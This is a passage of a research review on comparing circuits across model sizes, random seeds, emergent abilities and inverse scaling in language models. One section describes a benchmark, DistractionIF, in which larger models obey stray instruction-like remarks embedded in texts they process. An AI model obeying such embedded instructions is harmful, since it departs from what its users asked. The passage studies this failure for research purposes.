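| Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head matters most in each model, so the outline that Pythia models share may not extend to other families.

The Pythia column seems to conflict with the finding that name-mover heads perform much of the last step. However, removing the name-mover and inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points, so other heads may compensate when only the name movers are removed. The two studies also identify name movers differently, Tigges and colleagues by what a head would copy and *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* by where it attends.

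Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, found a similar divide between families by another method. They altered parts of each model outside its circuit to produce variants that should still do the task in the same way. If two models use the same algorithm, their variants should be about as similar across the two models as within each one. The score is 1 when this is so and 0 when variants of the same model are always more similar than variants of different models. For indirect object identification, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the families. The test is not fully independent of the earlier work, because it relies on circuits that Tigges and colleagues and Merullo and colleagues had identified.

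Even a part that recurs in every successful model may not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. With the scoring method that Tigges and colleagues used, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs. To show that a recurring part belongs to a task's mechanism, researchers need to check that removing it does less damage to unrelated tasks.

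### Two kinds of head for learning from examples

The relative importance of attention heads can also change with model size. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied few-shot learning, in which a model has to infer a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, it should complete "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" with "small". They tested 12 models: seven from Pythia (70M to 6.9B), four from GPT-2 (117M to 1.6B) and Llama 2 7B.

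Researchers had proposed two kinds of head as the main mechanism: induction heads and function-vector heads. Function-vector heads output a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short", and inserted the average into the run on the shuffled prompt:

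function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the average inserted − probability without it

A high score means that the head's output can tell the model which task to do when the examples no longer do so.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score did not overlap with the top 2% by induction score, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that carry function vectors.

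When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads, they skipped any that were among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They replaced the output of 1% to 20% of a model's heads with an average and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that had not been used to identify the function-vector heads.

In Pythia 70M, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did little more damage than removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Removing induction heads did seem to matter when heads that were also function-vector heads were not excluded, apparently because of this overlap.

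The result for the 70M model is hard to interpret. It has only 48 heads, so the top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 in Pythia 6.9B. Its function-vector scores are also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model may be too small to form function-vector heads. If so, the similar effects do not show that two working mechanisms contribute equally.

Function-vector scores did not rise steadily with model size either, although the importance of function-vector heads did grow with size. The highest scores were in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, which have unusually wide heads for their size, while Llama 2 7B had low scores.

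### Two measures that point to different heads

The finding seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who traced learning from earlier text to induction heads. But they used a different measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with this measure:

| Measure | Smallest models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | Both kinds of head matter about equally (70M) | Function-vector heads matter most, and induction heads little more than random ones (above 1B) |
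| Difference in loss between early and late tokens | Neither kind matters clearly more than random heads (below 160M) | Induction heads matter more, though their lead shrinks with size (above 345M) |

This is probably because the two measures test different skills. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, which an induction head can copy. In a few-shot prompt, the answer to the final question may not have appeared before, so the model has to apply the task to a new word. A researcher who used one measure for a small model and the other for a large one would find a change of mechanism caused by the switch in measures rather than by model size.

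*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. All three apply 36 layers to each text. One had all its layers from the start, another began with four layers and grew by copying blocks of layers during training, and the third applies one block of eight layers twice. In every model, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more, and removing induction heads hurt the difference in loss more.

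However, when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The balance between the two kinds of head can therefore shift without a change in depth. The control is imperfect because the models are not equally capable. On GSM8K with eight examples, the grown model scored about 7 points higher than the ordinary one.

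### Heads that work against the answer

A group of heads can seem unimportant because its members have opposite effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied candidate function-vector heads in Pythia 410M, 1B and 1.4B. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the sum was above 7, and the model had to label a fifth pair. "Writer" heads supported the right label, while "canceller" heads supported the wrong one.

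Wang tested two families of rules in each model. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. For one family of rules in the 410M model, removing the writers lowered the right label's lead by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both had almost no effect, so a researcher who only removed them together would have concluded that these heads did nothing.

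The models were not very good at these tasks, with accuracies of 54.6% to 60.8% when there were only two possible labels. The gains were also less consistent when Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with averages, ranging from −0.2 to +7.4 points. Yin and Steinhardt used a different method to select heads, so their function-vector heads may include fewer cancellers.

A canceller on one task can help on another. Removing one group of cancellers from the 410M model lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56 on an antonym task. A canceller in a failing model is therefore not necessarily a fault, and its presence alone does not explain the failure, since successful models may have cancellers too.

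### Which differences to discount

A difference in the position of a head is weak evidence of why a model fails, because the position can also differ between models that succeed. In Venkatesh's study, three Pythia models all preferred the correct name in indirect object identification, but the most important head was in layer 8 of the 160M model, layer 12 of the 1.4B model and layer 16 of the 6.9B model.

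Differences in the exact connections deserve even less weight, because they can arise within a single model. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search on the same kind of words in the same model, they got circuits with different connections that did the same computation. Their tests can detect a real difference, since the circuits differed in function as well as structure in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use separate mechanisms for copying and recall.

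Larger models can also be expected to have larger circuits, though the evidence for a steady trend is limited. Pythia has six sizes from 70M to 2.8B, and with six models, a correlation between model size and circuit size must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Of the four correlations that Tigges and colleagues report, only the one for greater-than exceeds this threshold. The correlation for indirect object identification also includes the 70M model, which failed at the task and had the smallest circuit, so it is not based only on models that succeeded.

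One reason for larger circuits may be that larger models have more heads of each kind. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that roughly 17% to 19% of heads had an identifiable specialised function in models with 124, 160 and 410 million parameters. That is about 25 heads in each of the two smaller models and about 70 in the largest.

Researchers can allow for such growth by estimating it from the successful models. If models with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion parameters all succeed and have 6, 8 and 10 heads of a certain type, a failing model with 200 million parameters should have about 4. Finding 4 would not explain the failure, but finding none would be a reason to try a restoring test.

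A change in the balance between induction and function-vector heads should count as weak evidence unless it is larger than the change among successful models. A missing type of supporting head is also weak evidence, since Pythia 160M succeeds without duplicate-token heads. It would be more informative if the failing model lacked a type that every successful model in the suite has, such as name-mover heads in Pythia. Pythia 70M and 160M would be a natural pair for testing this, because only the 160M learns indirect object identification. Tigges and colleagues left the 70M model out of their analysis of the algorithm, so they did not establish what it lacks.

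The most direct control tests the same two models on an easier version of the task that both can do. If only the larger model can add numbers with carries, researchers can search both models for the circuit that adds numbers without carries. Any difference between the models that also appears on the easier task is compatible with success in the smaller model. The agent memory study by Mao and colleagues includes a partial control of this kind. Their method detected the Manage circuit in Qwen3 0.6B, so it can find circuits in a model that small.

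## Random seeds: why models of the same size can differ

Most suites contain one training run per model size, so when a small model fails, a researcher cannot tell whether models of that size are unable to learn the task or this particular run was unlucky. This uncertainty applies to the single runs of Pythia 70M and 160M, which look like a good pair for studying indirect object identification because only the larger one learns the task.

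Suppose 30% of small runs and 90% of large runs learn a task. A researcher with one run of each has a 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% chance of seeing the small model fail and the large one succeed. They would be wrong to conclude that the task needs the larger size, because some small runs learn it too.

Testing more sizes does not remove the problem. If the success rates at four sizes are 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, training one model per size will produce a clean threshold about 71% of the time, with every model below some size failing and every model at or above it succeeding. The threshold will most often be at the third size, but it can also be at the second or fourth.

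Extra runs at the small size help, though slowly. If n runs all fail, the highest success rate that remains plausible by the usual 95% standard is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Runs, all failing | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |

### What changes with the seed

The seed fixes a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine new runs for each of five Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M, making ten per size with the originals. The runs differ in both initial weights and data order. Because the training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, the sequences themselves also differ between runs.

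Average benchmark scores hardly depend on the seed. Only two of the 50 runs, both at 410M, scored unusually far from the others of their size, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. Individual answers vary more. On two sets of science questions, the new runs' agreement with the original was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five runs at each of these sizes. Runs became more alike early in training, while they were learning how common each word is, and then diverged as they began to use context. The larger models slowly converged again. The smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had started, and predictions of rare words varied most. Seeds therefore matter most in small models,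 which are also the ones that tend to fail.

*Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, points out that most circuit analysis examines a single model, so it is usually unknown whether the circuit exists in a run with another seed. The evidence from Pythia 14M is mixed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that strong attention to the previous token began around step 1,000 in every run. But *Start Making Sense(s)* traced nine runs and found that the heads that matter most for interpreting ambiguous words are in different layers in different runs.

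### Clusters of successful and failing runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied how success depends on chance by training 200 small transformers per size on addition and 250 per size on counting. The addition models learned from sums with up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They wrote the answer in reverse order, with hints marking which digits belong together. The counting models had to list the numbers from one value to another, in sequences up to twice as long as any in training.

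At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. As models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, and a plot with one run per size would usually show such a jump. The share of addition runs that reached at least 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose much more gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three.

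The shape of each scaling curve depended on which runs it included. On the counting task, one seed gave an abrupt jump as model size increased, while another gave almost a straight line. Using the same seed number at every size does not make the runs comparable, because the number produces unrelated initial weights in models of different shapes.

Zhao and colleagues use "minimum capacity" for the smallest size at which a task can be learned, and place it where the high-scoring cluster first appears. For addition, this was three layers in models with eight heads per layer, or two heads per layer in models with six layers. Larger models were needed for most runs to succeed. The boundary is not exact, since an appendix lists two layers among the depths with the clearest clusters. One layer was never enough for counting, because one-layer models of any width counted almost perfectly at the lengths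 they had trained on but failed on longer sequences.

A model's size is enough to explain its failure only if the model is below the minimum capacity. Above that capacity, size only changes the probability of success, and a larger model isn't always more likely to succeed. On the counting task, widening the models lowered the success rate over part of the range.

### Clusters under a continuous score

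Because exact match exaggerates small differences in skill when answers are long, it could split runs of nearly equal skill into separate clusters.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous error score:

error = average, over all test sequences, of the highest loss on any one token

For each sequence, they gave the model the correct text up to each token, measured the loss on that token, and kept only the highest loss. Averaging over all the tokens would hide most failures, because a failing run may get only a few digits wrong. The score has no cutoff between right and wrong, so if all the runs had similar token losses, their scores would also be similar.

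On the addition task, the runs still formed two clusters at the same model sizes where their accuracy did, so a cutoff in the metric cannot be the only cause of the clusters. The evidence from counting is weaker because the failing runs' errors varied widely. Neither result shows that successful runs use a different mechanism from failing ones, since the score measures only outputs.

### Eighty copies of a language model

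Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues randomised part of a trained one. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B new random weights in its last attention layer and the layer that produces the logits, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times with different seeds, and did the same with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

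When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5B model scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one still near zero and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5B copies already did so at 10%.

The two clusters at 0.5B also appeared in the loss on MMLU. A test of the hypothesis that the values came from a single-peaked distribution gave p < 0.001. The loss on ordinary training text had only one peak, so the clusters do not simply reflect better and worse runs overall.

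These copies are an imperfect substitute for full training runs because they share all the other pretrained weights, including most of the model's knowledge, and differ only in how they relearn to use that knowledge. Independent runs could vary more, or in other ways. The upper cluster also begins at 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, so membership mainly shows that a copy has learned the answer format. The researchers also trained the 1.5B model on five passes through the data but the 0.5B model on only two, which may explain some of the larger model's reliability.

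### When Pythia models acquire an ability

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the complete training runs of the ten Pythia models at each size from 14M to 410M. They tested four tasks with one main prompt each: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification. A run succeeded if its top prediction at the end of training was the right token. For each successful run, they looked for the first checkpoint that gave the right answer.

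Larger models succeeded more often and, on average, earlier. On the copying task, all ten runs succeeded at both 160M and 410M, but some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size succeeded at very different times. Within a run, the probability of the right token usually stayed low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because probability is a continuous measure, exact-match scoring did not create the jump.

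Indirect object identification was harder. Baherwani and colleagues report that most runs often lack this ability even at about the size of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The original Pythia 160M may therefore be one of the luckier runs of its size. But their test is stricter than comparing the logits of the two names, so a run could fail it and still give the right name the higher logit.

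They compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it to find out what had changed. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the prompt but replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later checkpoint, so the head copied from different positions while everything else still came from the earlier weights. After testing each head this way, they patched the 16 most effective heads together, which recovered most of the rise in the right token's probability. For copying, the patched heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, which are the two parts of the induction circuit.

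This restoring test, in which the donor and recipient are almost the same model, suggests that the earlier checkpoint could already process the right information but did not attend to it. Choosing the heads by their effect on the same prompt probably exaggerates the recovery, though. When the researchers tried other copying prompts on the 410M models, only seven of the ten runs solved them all. Within those seven, the top 16 heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. The prompts evidently share part of a mechanism, but one prompt cannot represent the whole task.

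All these models have fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the tasks are simple. The patching explains only what a run gained when it succeeded, and does not show that runs that never succeed lack the same attention patterns.

### Why a larger model may have better odds

In ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which attention pattern a model should learn, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on two artificial tasks with a known pattern. In one, each output bit depended on whether three particular bits out of 16 contained an odd number of ones. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly as attention heads learned to attend to the right positions. In the other, each new cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing attention towards the right positions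 removed the delay in both tasks.

More heads sped up learning, provided each head was wide enough for the task. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently. If each of h heads has a probability q of finding it during training, the probability that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − q)^h

With q at 2%, this is 62% for the 48 heads of Pythia 70M and 95% for the 144 heads of Pythia 160M. Real heads do not learn independently, and many tasks need several patterns at once. But the calculation shows how a larger model could succeed more often even if a smaller one could form every type of part it has.

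A run may also fail because training ends too soon. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a simplified model that must learn to attend to one of T tokens. Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant token initially gets only 1/T of it and the model learns slowly what to do with that token. As it improves, it benefits more from attending to the token, and greater attention speeds up the learning in turn. The result is a long plateau followed by a sharp drop in loss:

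plateau length ∝ T × √d / B

Here d is the number of values that describe each token, and B is the number of times the relevant token appears in the text. In ordinary two-layer transformers, the plateau grew somewhat more slowly with T and faster with d. If the plateau lasts longer than the training run, the model will seem to lack the ability. Training a failing model for longer can test whether this has happened.

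### When a failing run has learned another rule

Some models fail because they learned the wrong rule, not because they lack a part. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, while the simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". On test sentences that distinguish the rules, three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule and applied it consistently. A circuit search in one of these failing six-layer models would find a working mechanism for the wrong rule.

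Some runs do not settle on a rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that with certain seeds, accuracy on the distinguishing sentences kept swinging even though the training loss was steady. Whether such a run counts as a success depends on when training stops, so researchers should check several late checkpoints before classifying it.

### Comparing successful and failing runs of one size

When some runs of one size succeed and others fail, researchers can compare them directly, sometimes with several models on each side. The models have the same depth, width, number of heads and amount of training, so none of these can explain the failure. If five of ten runs succeed, and exactly those five contain a certain type of head, the probability of that match by chance is 1 in 252. A search through hundreds of unrelated properties would probably still produce a match or two, so the finding needs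 checking in new runs.

As with models of different sizes, researchers still have to match heads by function and cannot simply copy activations across.

A part found only in successful runs may not cause their success. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses, with 15 runs for each combination of settings. The training examples fitted both a counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses) and a nesting rule (parentheses also pair up properly). All the models reached at least 99% on similar examples, but they differed on strings such as "))((", which fit the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

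Two types of attention head were more common in models that followed the nesting rule. Both picked out the positions where too many parentheses had closed, but only one type did so regardless of the last symbol. The researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with the consistent type became worse at the nesting rule, as expected. Models with the other type became better at it, so those heads had been hindering the rule even though they were more common in models that followed it. The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by only 0.6% on average, so an ablation has to be tested on the examples where the runs differ.

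Researchers can also do restoring tests between runs. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models' final losses were within 5% of one another. After they were finetuned to calculate angles, a new task, their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%.

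Yang and Park then trained two poor runs to reproduce the activations of one of the best runs at a middle-to-late layer, and kept this objective during finetuning. Their accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Training them instead to reproduce the good run's output probabilities left their accuracy at about 7%. The good run's advantage therefore came from how it represented the cities, which the poor runs did not learn from its output probabilities.

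They repeated the test on Pythia with questions that combine two facts, such as which country a person's city is in. The worst of the ten 160M runs answered 22% correctly after ordinary finetuning and 40% after learning to match a better run's activations in a late layer. Learning to match its own original activations gave only 26%. This result is weaker evidence than patching, because the extra training may build a mechanism instead of restoring one. The result also concerns what a model can learn from finetuning, not what it can do beforehand.

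Yang and Park recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights or its data order would do in a new combination, so lucky initial weights alone do not explain the good runs.

The ten Pythia 160M runs are a good place to start for indirect object identification. Researchers could score them all with the same continuous measure, look for the parts that separate the successes from the failures, and test them by ablation and restoration. They could then look for the same parts in the ten 70M runs. If a few of those runs have them and succeed, the larger size improves the odds of success but is not required. If none do, 70M may be below the minimum capacity, though ten failures would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

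## Inverse scaling: tasks on which larger models fail

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. To explain it, researchers look for something the large model has gained that causes the error. This reverses the expected results of the causal tests. Removing the suspected part should correct the large model's error, and strengthening it in the small model should cause the same error.

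There may be no such part. Take the question "A beagle is not a type of …?", with the options "dog" (A) and "pigeon" (B). If a small model picks B and a large one picks A, there are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happens on the beagle question | What tests should find |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger competing mechanism | The large model encodes "not", but the link between beagles and dogs outweighs it | Removing the competing mechanism lifts the large model above chance |
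| A lost ability | The small model handles "not" and the large one doesn't | Removing parts of the large model never lifts it above chance, but supplying the missing information does |
| A small model that is right for the wrong reason | The small model prefers the letter B whatever the question | The small model fails when the options change places |

Developers usually train each size separately, so a "lost" ability may be one that the large model never learned.

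### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but no first or second prizes. They tested the tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including private models that contestants could not use when designing their tasks. Human raters agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of a sample from each winning task, so mislabelled answers do not explain the results.

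The group proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | 4 | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" |
| The model imitates human errors in its training text | 1 | Judge whether a valid logical argument is correct |
| The prompt contains an easier "distractor" task | 4 | Answer a question that contains "not" |
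| The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | 2 | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which every good bet won |

These causes are hypotheses based on the prompts and scores, not on the models' internals.

The beagle question comes from NeQA, one of the distractor tasks. The real task is to answer the negated question, and the distractor task is to answer it as if "not" were missing. The smallest models scored close to chance, apparently because they could not handle the question format. Above roughly 10²² operations of training compute, many model families scored below chance because they had learned to answer the question but ignored the negation.

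A simple formula shows how this produces a decline. Suppose a model does the real task on a share t of the questions, does the distractor task on a share d, and guesses between two options on the rest:

accuracy = t + (1 − t − d)/2 = 1/2 + (t − d)/2

A small model that can do neither task scores 50%. A medium-sized model with t = 0.05 and d = 0.55 scores 25%, and a large model with t = 0.7 and d = 0.2 scores 75%. The medium-sized model scores lowest, although it does the real task slightly more often than the small one. Accuracy depends only on the difference between t and d, so a score of 50% can mean that a model does neither task or that it does both equally often.

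Another winning task, Modus Tollens, shows how a small model can answer correctly without reasoning correctly. A typical item states that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The model must say whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. In most model families, small models scored near 100% and large ones near 0%. But the right answer to every item was "Yes", so a model that always says "Yes" would score 100% without using any logic, a limitation McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. A slight shift in preference from "Yes" to "No" could account for the whole fall. Adding invalid arguments, for which the answer is "No", would show whether the small models can distinguish them from valid ones.

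### Declines that reverse at larger sizes

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on the 11 tasks. The largest took more than four times as much compute to train as any model in the original contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then rose, and on one it improved throughout.

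Wei and colleagues propose an explanation that matches the formula above. In their account, medium-sized models learn the easier distractor task first, so d rises before t. The largest models then learn the real task, and t overtakes d. They call this speculative and did not test it. They add that measuring the distractor task separately would be an imperfect check, because being able to do one task may also help a model do the other. For example, a model has to know that a beagle is a dog to answer the beagle question properly.

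The recovery was often modest. On several of the U-shaped tasks, the 540-billion-parameter model did no better than the smallest model, or did only about as well as chance. Because there were four sizes and one training run at each, a single unusual run could create or hide a U-shape.

Adding one worked example to the prompt turned the four remaining declines into U-shaped or flat curves. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on Modus Tollens was close to 100% at every model size. The large models could therefore still judge such arguments, but failed to do so when they had to answer immediately.

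GPT-4, the newest model McKenzie and colleagues compared, had mixed results on the five tasks for which they had scores. It was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but scored below chance, and below every GPT-3 model, on the task of changing the end of a famous phrase. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so we can infer little about current models from these scores. Newer benchmarks test more recent models for related failures.

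### Declines during training

The same kind of decline can occur while a single model trains. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested the eight Pythia models at eight checkpoints each, on ten of the prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On five of the 12 tests, accuracy fell with both size and training, and it fell faster during training in larger models. Four prize tasks, including NeQA and Modus Tollens, showed no clear pattern, possibly because the Pythia models are too small for a decline to appear.

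Their statistical tests treat the 64 scores on each task as independent, but the scores come from only eight training runs, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

In the Resisting Correction task, a model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. Larger Pythia models were generally better at this, but the 12B model got worse late in training. Researchers could copy attention patterns between its checkpoints from before and after the decline to look for the heads that began to "correct" the text.

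### Heads that copy false examples

The best internal evidence about a harmful mechanism comes from a different kind of error, studied in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models up to 40 labelled examples before a question. In some prompts all the labels were wrong in a consistent way, so every positive film review, for instance, was labelled "negative". With 40 examples, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate after wrong labels than after right ones.

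The researchers converted the residual stream after each layer into a prediction to find where the error arose. In the early layers, predictions were about equally accurate with right and wrong labels. Beyond a certain layer, wrong labels made predictions less accurate. With wrong labels, predictions from the middle layers were therefore correct more often than the model's final output.

Removing all layers after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing only the attention heads in those layers raised it to 47.6%, while removing only the MLPs raised it to just 38.0%.

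Halawi and colleagues then looked for what they call false induction heads, which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current item. They picked the five strongest using an artificial task and set their outputs to zero on 14 real datasets. This closed an average of 38.9% of the gap in performance between prompts with right and wrong labels, with little loss on prompts with right labels. Zeroing five random heads barely reduced the gap. The five selected heads also raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the true one, whereas random sets of heads had no effect on the difference.

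This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the error, but not that they cause inverse scaling. Halawi and colleagues removed these specific heads only in GPT-J. In three models of different sizes, they removed all the late attention heads:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy with wrong labels | Same, without late heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 42.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 37.4% | 47.6% |
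| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 45.2% | 44.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The benefit does not grow steadily with size, and the largest model shows none. The three models do not form a scale suite, so differences other than size may matter. In four Pythia models from 410M to 12B, predictions from intermediate layers are also more accurate than the final output when the prompt contains wrong labels, and Halawi and colleagues conclude that model size does not seem to affect this. A mechanism that lowers accuracy by the same amount at every size cannot explain why larger models do worse.

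### Stray instructions in a text

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, found that larger models did worse on a more practical task. In each item of their benchmark, DistractionIF, a model must do something with a text, such as translate it. The text contains three stray remarks that look like instructions, for example a leftover note to format the output as JSON. A model passes only if it does the task and ignores all three.

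When the models answered without writing out their reasoning first, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66.0% of the items and the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. Reasoning made the dense Qwen3 models (up to 32 billion parameters) worse, but it helped the three models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Newer proprietary models, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better, though none was fully reliable.

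The small model may succeed because it can't follow an instruction to produce JSON, even when the instruction comes from the user. Ignoring a stray instruction would then take no skill. Giving each model the same instructions as real user requests would test this.

To look for the cause, Su and colleagues took 131 items on which the 235B model had failed every criterion. Using each smaller Qwen3 model, they compared the perplexity of that failed answer with that of a correct answer written by Gemini 3 Pro. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means that the model assigns the tokens a higher probability on average.

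| Model | Correct answer | Distracted answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

From 1.7B upwards, the ratio shrinks with size. This trend describes the models' outputs, although Su and colleagues call it a mechanistic explanation. Several internal changes could produce it. Attention heads might copy more from the stray instructions, the representation of the user's request might weaken, or the larger models might be better at predicting JSON.

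Some of the change may be unrelated to obeying instructions. Larger models predict almost all text better, which pushes both perplexities, and therefore their ratio, towards 1. If both losses had shrunk in the same proportion between 0.6B and 32B, the ratio would still have fallen from 2.24 to about 1.66. The distracted answers also came from another Qwen3 model, so the larger Qwen3 models may assign them high probability because the style is similar to their own. Correct answers by the same 235B model would make a better comparison.

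Averaging over a whole answer also hides where the model goes wrong. Once an answer has begun in JSON, the rest of the formatting is easy to predict, even for a model that would never have started that way. The probabilities at the first token where the two answers differ would be more informative.

The ratio does not determine behaviour either. The correct answer remained more likely on average at every size. When Su and colleagues trained the 8B model to ignore stray instructions, its average pass rate across the three prompt formats rose from 59.1% to 69.3%, above that of the untrained 0.6B model. But its ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, far below the 0.6B model's 2.24.

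Larger models are not always more vulnerable to irrelevant text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added misleading material that resembled the question to 11 benchmarks. The average score fell by 43.9% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model and by 40.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. They use "inverse scaling" for a different trend, in which accuracy falls as models reason for longer.

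### Choosing problems after seeing the scores

Ordinary benchmarks also contain questions on which small models do better. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models (up to 10 billion parameters) beat large ones (70 billion or more) by over 5 percentage points. The average lead on these was 28.4 points. Hakim attributes the errors to large models writing too much, and retested seven models on the 115 problems with an instruction to be brief:

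| Models | Usual prompt | Brief answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 84.4% | 81.3% | −3.1 |
| Large | 40.2% | 66.5% | +26.3 |

On the selected problems from the GSM8K and MMLU-STEM benchmarks, the large models overtook the small ones. If brevity caused this change, the large models had not lost the ability to solve these problems.

However, Hakim selected the problems because the large models had done badly on them. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, which tends not to repeat when the prompt changes. Hakim lists 19 small models and four large ones, although the text mentions 10 and 11. To see how large the effect of luck could be, suppose that each of the 23 listed models has a 70% chance of solving any given problem, independently of the others and regardless of size. The small models would still lead by more than 5 points on about 38% of problems, where they would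 average 74% and the large ones 48%.

If a new prompt merely redrew each model's result at random, both groups would return to 70%. The large models would appear to gain 22 points and the small ones to lose 4, much like Hakim's result, even though the prompt had no real effect. The large group changes more because an average over four models varies more by chance than an average over 19.

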